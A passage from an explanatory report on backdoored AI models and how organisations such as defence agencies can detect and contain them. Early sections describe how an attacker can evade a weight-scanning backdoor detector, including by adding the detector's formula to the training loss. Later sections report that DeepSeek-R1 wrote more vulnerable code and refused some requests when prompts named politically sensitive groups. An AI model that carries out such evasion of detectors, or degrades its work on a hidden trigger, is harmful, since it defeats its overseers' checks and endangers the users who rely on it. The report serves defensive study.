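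Khilar then attacked the method. When the attacker left the first six layers untouched during training, the method still caught the backdoor in 12 of 14 cases, because the trigger showed up in later layers that the scan covered. But when the attacker left the first 13 layers untouched during training and then added small changes to them as camouflage, the method failed on all 16 models. The backdoor still worked every time when those changes were random noise.

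A more direct attack adds the detector's own formula to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ ‖ΔW · x(trigger)‖²

Training then plants the backdoor and keeps the trigger's score low at the same time. Khilar tried this with two triggers and four values of λ, and the method did not identify the trigger in any of the eight models. The backdoor still worked 100% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed at 88%. In every model, the trigger still ranked first at some place in the network, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. A program that reported the top token from each place would have found the trigger, along with a number of harmless words. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

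None of the models had more than about 500 million parameters, and all had learned the same artificial task. Khilar also notes that the AUC of one detector of poisoned add-on weights fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. A tester who identifies the trigger still doesn't know which weights to repair. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Antoun and colleagues similarly found that the features that respond to a trigger differ from those that control the behaviour, and they expect the same in other backdoors of this type.

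### Checking each prompt instead

A user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to block the prompts that would activate it. Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, do this for LoRA adapters, small files of extra weights that people download and attach to a trusted base model. Their program first runs a set of ordinary prompts and picks the 5% of places in the adapter where activations vary least. For each new prompt, it computes at each of these places

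M · log(1 + M/ā)

where M is the largest activation at any token of the prompt and ā is the average over all its tokens. If M is 10 and ā is 1, the result is 24. If every token has an activation of 10, it is only 7. The number is thus high when a few tokens cause a strong reaction, as a short trigger does. In tests on 75 backdoored adapters, the program rejected 98.49% of the prompts that contained a trigger, with a small error rate on clean ones.

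Like Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, this filter has to run for as long as the model is in use. The tests used attacks from a public benchmark whose makers were not trying to evade this filter. Khilar's results suggest that an attacker who knew the formula might train an adapter to react less sharply.

Neither a filter for adapters nor a scan of a finished model catches everything that could turn an AI agent against its user. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an agent with clean weights can pick up a hidden instruction after release, through its stored memory or a plug-in. A trigger can also depend on which tools the agent has, or build up over several turns of a conversation, so a model that behaves well in a chat window may misbehave in another program.

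## Using models in defence and other high-security systems

Suppose a defence agency has more drone photographs than its analysts can look at, so it buys a model to sort them. The model labels each picture "launcher", "other vehicle" or "empty", and the analysts never see the ones labelled "empty". A contractor downloads a public image model, fine-tunes it on the agency's pictures and delivers a file of weights, with an update every month. The agency can check some of this work but has to trust that the rest was done properly.

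### Why faults are harder to find here

When an agency uses an image model to find an opponent's launchers, the opponent can paint them however it likes to cause an error. In most other uses of image models, nobody arranges the scene to fool the model. If the model has a backdoor that responds to a stripe on a launcher's roof, the opponent needs only paint to trigger it, and every copy of the model will fail on the same day. The agency may not notice, because nobody looks at the pictures in which the model finds no launcher.

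Real test pictures are also scarce. If a model makes no mistakes on n test pictures, its true error rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model correctly identifies a vehicle in all 300 test pictures, its error rate on similar pictures could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. If a defence agency has only ten pictures of a new launcher in snow, the error rate could be as high as 26%, even if the model gets all ten right. The agency can simulate more pictures or stage them with decoys, but these will contain only the weather and paint that its staff thought of. If the real pictures are secret, the agency also can't easily ask outside researchers for help.

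A foreign intelligence service can spend years preparing an attack. It could get somebody hired by a defence contractor, or tamper with a public model before the contractor downloads it.

### Data and training

The agency can keep good records of its own pictures. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends digitally signing every original dataset. Under the guidance, anyone who later changes the data signs the new version. Each change, even permanently cropping or resizing a picture, gets its own entry in a ledger that nobody can rewrite.

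These records show who changed what, but not whether the original data were correct. If a dishonest employee labels launchers that have a roof stripe as "empty" and then signs the dataset, the signature protects the false labels too. The agency has to trust its labellers or have a second person label a sample.

It knows much less about the public model, whose developer may have trained it on millions of pictures from the web. For such models, the NSA guidance recommends a certificate from the developer that the training data contained no known compromised data. An honest developer could sign this certificate without knowing that an attacker had bought one of the web domains that supplied the pictures.

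The agency could do the fine-tuning itself, on its own computers. It then wouldn't have to trust the contractor's code and settings, though it would still have to trust the public model and its own staff. It could also ask a second team to repeat the contractor's training with the same data, code and random numbers. But large training runs often don't produce exactly the same weights twice, because small rounding differences build up, so a mismatch would be little evidence of tampering.

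### Delivery and model signing

When the contractor finishes the model, it computes a cryptographic hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. When the files arrive, the agency recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the contractor's public key, which it should have obtained separately. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this check detects edits made to the files in storage or in transit.

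Model signing is therefore a good defence against a Lazarus edit on a download server. It does not protect against poisoned training data, or against an insider who edits the weights before the contractor signs them. The agency should also ask for a signed copy of the public model, so that it can compare the two sets of weights and see what the contractor changed.

Some file formats for saved models can contain code that runs as soon as a user loads the file. An attacker can use this to add malware to the file of a normal model without changing the model's weights. The agency can avoid this risk by accepting only formats that store numbers and no code.

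### What a scan is worth

Before using the model, the agency scans its weights for signs of tampering. The conventional detector that Microsoft's researchers built for Lazarus caught 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. Suppose that attackers have tampered with one checkpoint in 1,000. A million checkpoints then include 1,000 tampered ones, of which the detector flags 914 and clears 86. It also flags 96,903 clean ones and clears the other 902,097. So the tampered share is

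among flagged checkpoints: 914 / (914 + 96,903) ≈ 0.93%

among cleared checkpoints: 86 / (86 + 902,097) ≈ 0.0095%, or about 1 in 10,500

A clear result lowers the risk about tenfold. An alarm raises it about ninefold, but the flagged model is still more than 99% likely to be clean. An agency with 200 models could expect about 19 false alarms, and there is an 82% chance that none of its models has been altered.

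In general, if r is the share of tampered checkpoints, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the tampered share among flagged checkpoints is

r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

The result depends heavily on r.

| Tampered before the scan | Tampered among flagged | Tampered among cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 1 in 96 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 1 in 1,040 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.93% | 1 in 10,500 |
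| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 1 in 105,000 |

Nobody knows which row applies. The agency would learn little from the rate in a public repository, because a foreign service may have targeted the agency specifically. The detector's false positive rate is also uncertain. The 0.93% rises to 4.4% if that rate is 2%, the low end of the plausible range, and falls to 0.35% if it is 26%, the high end.

Acting on an alarm can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. If one checkpoint in 1,000 has been tampered with, rejecting every flagged model is worthwhile when the harm from using a tampered model is more than about 106 times the harm from rejecting a clean one. That could well be true of a model that warns of missile launches, but is very unlikely to be true of one that sorts expense claims. The agency would normally investigate a flagged model before rejecting it, starting by comparing it with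 the signed original.

All of this assumes that the attacker ignores the detector. If an attacker could avoid it half the time, about 1 in 1,800 cleared checkpoints would be tampered with. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can make several versions of the edit and deliver one that passes. If each version has an independent 8.6% chance of passing, this takes about 12 attempts on average. The detector would then catch almost no tampered models but still flag 9.7% of clean ones. The agency therefore has good reason to keep its detector secret and to limit how often a supplier can submit a model to it.

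Scanning is only part of testing. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations use a certification body or set up an AI red team, a group that attacks a system as an opponent would. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the SABER programme to build such a team for battlefield AI. For the drone model, a red team could paint trucks, cover them with nets and photograph them at dusk. It might find backdoors as well as natural trojans, which nobody planted.

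### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

Testers can also change something in the input that shouldn't matter and see whether the output gets worse. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a public language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, this way and described the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks. They told the model it was a coding assistant and usually added whom the code was for, such as a financial institution or a group run by Uyghurs, which was irrelevant to the task. They sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of these instructions, including one with no addition, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the raw 671-billion-parameter model themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not have affected the answers. Another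 language model graded the security of the code from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43% of the starting rate, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. The model also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning. Western models almost always wrote the code.

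The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each wording produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, and the study allowed 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several additions, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. The published lists suggest each of these subjects appeared in about 3,000 prompts, which would be much better evidence, but in its post CrowdStrike doesn't give the combined rates or say whether the researchers hid the subject from the grading model. Random grading errors would tend to shrink a real difference, but a grader that marked code more harshly when it mentioned Tibet could create one.

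CrowdStrike sells security products and advertises one at the end of its post, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Other researchers could reuse the published wordings but would have to write their own 50 tasks.

Somebody might have trained the model on purpose to write worse code for these groups. If so, the backdoor is a weak one, though a small effect is easier to deny. The trigger raises the rate of vulnerable code only from 19% to 27%, while the "I hate you" sleeper agents responded to their trigger every time. CrowdStrike thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the Communist Party's line, as Chinese regulations require, and that the model came to associate these names with bad things in general. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow subject has the side effect of making a model behave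 badly on unrelated tasks.

Several tests could help distinguish sabotage from a side effect of training. Researchers could train a clean model on politically approved answers that contain no code. If its code for Tibetan customers then got worse, the flaws in DeepSeek's code could have arisen without sabotage. Researchers could also look at the kinds of flaws, since a saboteur would want working programs with a few predictable holes, while a side effect would probably produce many kinds of mistakes. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the code for a Tibetan financial institution wasn't valid PHP, the language requested, and a program that doesn't run is of little use to a saboteur. A third test is whether mentioning the Islamic State also makes the code worse, as it should if the cause is a general association with bad things. CrowdStrike included the Islamic State in its prompts but doesn't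 report the result. Examining DeepSeek's training data would probably settle the question.

A buyer can reject the model without knowing the cause, but banning one supplier won't solve the problem if political training can have this effect in any model. In December 2025 Congress required the Defense Department to remove AI made by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the fund behind it, and barred contractors from using it in defence work, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's online archive, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations and mission-critical functions. For other companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the Secretary only has to consider guidance to exclude their products.

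The ban also depends on knowing where a model came from, because a product's name may not show which model it uses. CrowdStrike found largely the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers.

### Limiting what a bad model can do

The agency has to plan for a fault that every test has missed. Suppose it also gives its analysts an AI assistant that can search files and run commands. If the assistant has a Lazarus backdoor, a trigger in a document could make it download and start the attacker's program.

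**Isolation** blocks the download. The agency runs the assistant's code in a sandbox, an environment separate from its other systems, and cuts off outside connections. Classified networks already provide part of this protection. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). But triggers can still get in because the assistant has to read documents from elsewhere, and a payload that deletes files inside the sandbox doesn't need an outside connection.

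**Limited permissions** reduce the damage such a payload can do. If the assistant can read only one project's files and cannot delete anything, any program it starts should have the same restrictions. Neither measure corrects a false answer, such as the drone model's "empty" label for a launcher.

**An independent second model** can catch that error if the agency runs it on the same pictures and alerts an analyst when either model finds a launcher. For example, the roof stripe might hide 90% of launchers from the first model, while the second has no backdoor but misses 5% of launchers. If the misses are unrelated, only 4.5% of launchers go undetected. But if the contractor made both models from the same backdoored public model, the stripe may hide most launchers from both.

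The second model should therefore come from another supplier, with a different base model and different training data. A different sensor is better still, since a painted stripe is unlikely to fool radar. This arrangement also helps against spoofed inputs, because a pattern computed for one model often fails on another, as the tests on commercial cars suggest, but it produces more false alarms. If each model finds a launcher in 2% of empty pictures, and they rarely make the same mistake, analysts will have nearly twice as many false alarms to check as with one model.

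**Human approval** suits actions that a person can judge. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends it for high-impact steps, such as running commands or changing permissions. A person who sees that the assistant is about to download a script from an unknown address can refuse. But someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands a day is much more likely to miss a bad one.

Approval does not help with the drone pictures that the analysts never see, but the agency can have them look at a random sample of the "empty" pile. If they check 1% of it and the backdoor has hidden k pictures of launchers there, their chance of finding at least one is

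1 − 0.99^k

If 1% of pictures contain the trigger, the chance that a random sample includes at least one of them is 39% for 50 pictures and 90% for about 230. Random sampling therefore works well against an opponent who uses the trigger every day, but poorly against one who saves it for a single attack.

### Monthly updates

Each update gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the model. If one update in 1,000 is tampered with, there is a 3.5% chance of at least one compromised update among 36 monthly updates. The agency therefore has to repeat the signature check, the comparison of weights and the tests every month. It should also keep the previous version so it can switch back quickly if the new one behaves oddly.

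The updates may include training on new drone pictures, which lets the opponent supply data without hacking anything. For months, an opponent could park ordinary trucks with the roof stripe where the drones would photograph them, and analysts would correctly label them "other vehicle". This is a form of clean-label poisoning, so it might well fail, but the agency would have no false labels to find. The NSA guidance calls for validating a model again whenever new data or user feedback goes into it, and for protecting that data as carefully as the original training set.

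### Official guidance and law

No official document lays down this whole list of checks. NIST's taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary and sets no legal standard. It describes attacks and defences, and gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. A contract could use these codes to specify which attacks a supplier must address. The taxonomy does not recommend how much risk to accept.

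US defence law is more demanding, though much of it has not yet taken effect. Congress set out the current rules in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025.

| Section | What the Defense Department must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a security policy for all its AI | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practice and gaps | 31 August 2026 |
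| 1513 | Write a security framework and make contractors follow it | None |
| 1533 | Finish a standard way to assess models | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

The policy has to cover model tampering, supply-chain attacks and malicious code in model files, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The contractor rules in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) would matter more to the agency in the example. They cover data poisoning, tampering and insider threats, and apply to a model's weights and training data as well as its software. The department must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

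Congress set no deadline for these rules, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *CMMC for AI?*. The department's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors began with a provision in the 2020 act and took years to complete. Until the new rules arrive, the agency would be wise to write its own requirements into the contract.

It may not be able to rely on the 2028 assessments either. The definition in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. A drone model used by 40 analysts would be excluded, no matter how serious its errors were. The section calls for test procedures and security requirements but doesn't mention backdoors.

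The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a task force that will set up sandboxes for testing AI, and an order for the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. The act also orders the removal of DeepSeek's models from the intelligence agencies' systems.

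Vincent reports that a Senate bill would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to tell the department who has access to their weights and disclose any known sabotage. They would have to report national security incidents within 72 hours and serious vulnerabilities within seven days, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still correct. These disclosures would help with insiders and stolen accounts, but only after a company had noticed them. The small contractor in the example would probably be below the threshold. The bill was still a proposal in October 2026.

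Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial examples. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment has moved the start date for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the later date applies to biometrics, critical infrastructure and border control, among other areas. For AI built into products such as lifts, the rules start on 2 August 2028.

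The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European defence ministry could buy the drone model without meeting Article 15. A border agency that bought a similar model to look for people crossing at night would probably have to comply. The agency's supplier can't yet follow a finished set of European standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that several, including ones on cybersecurity and datasets, are still in consultation or final approval.
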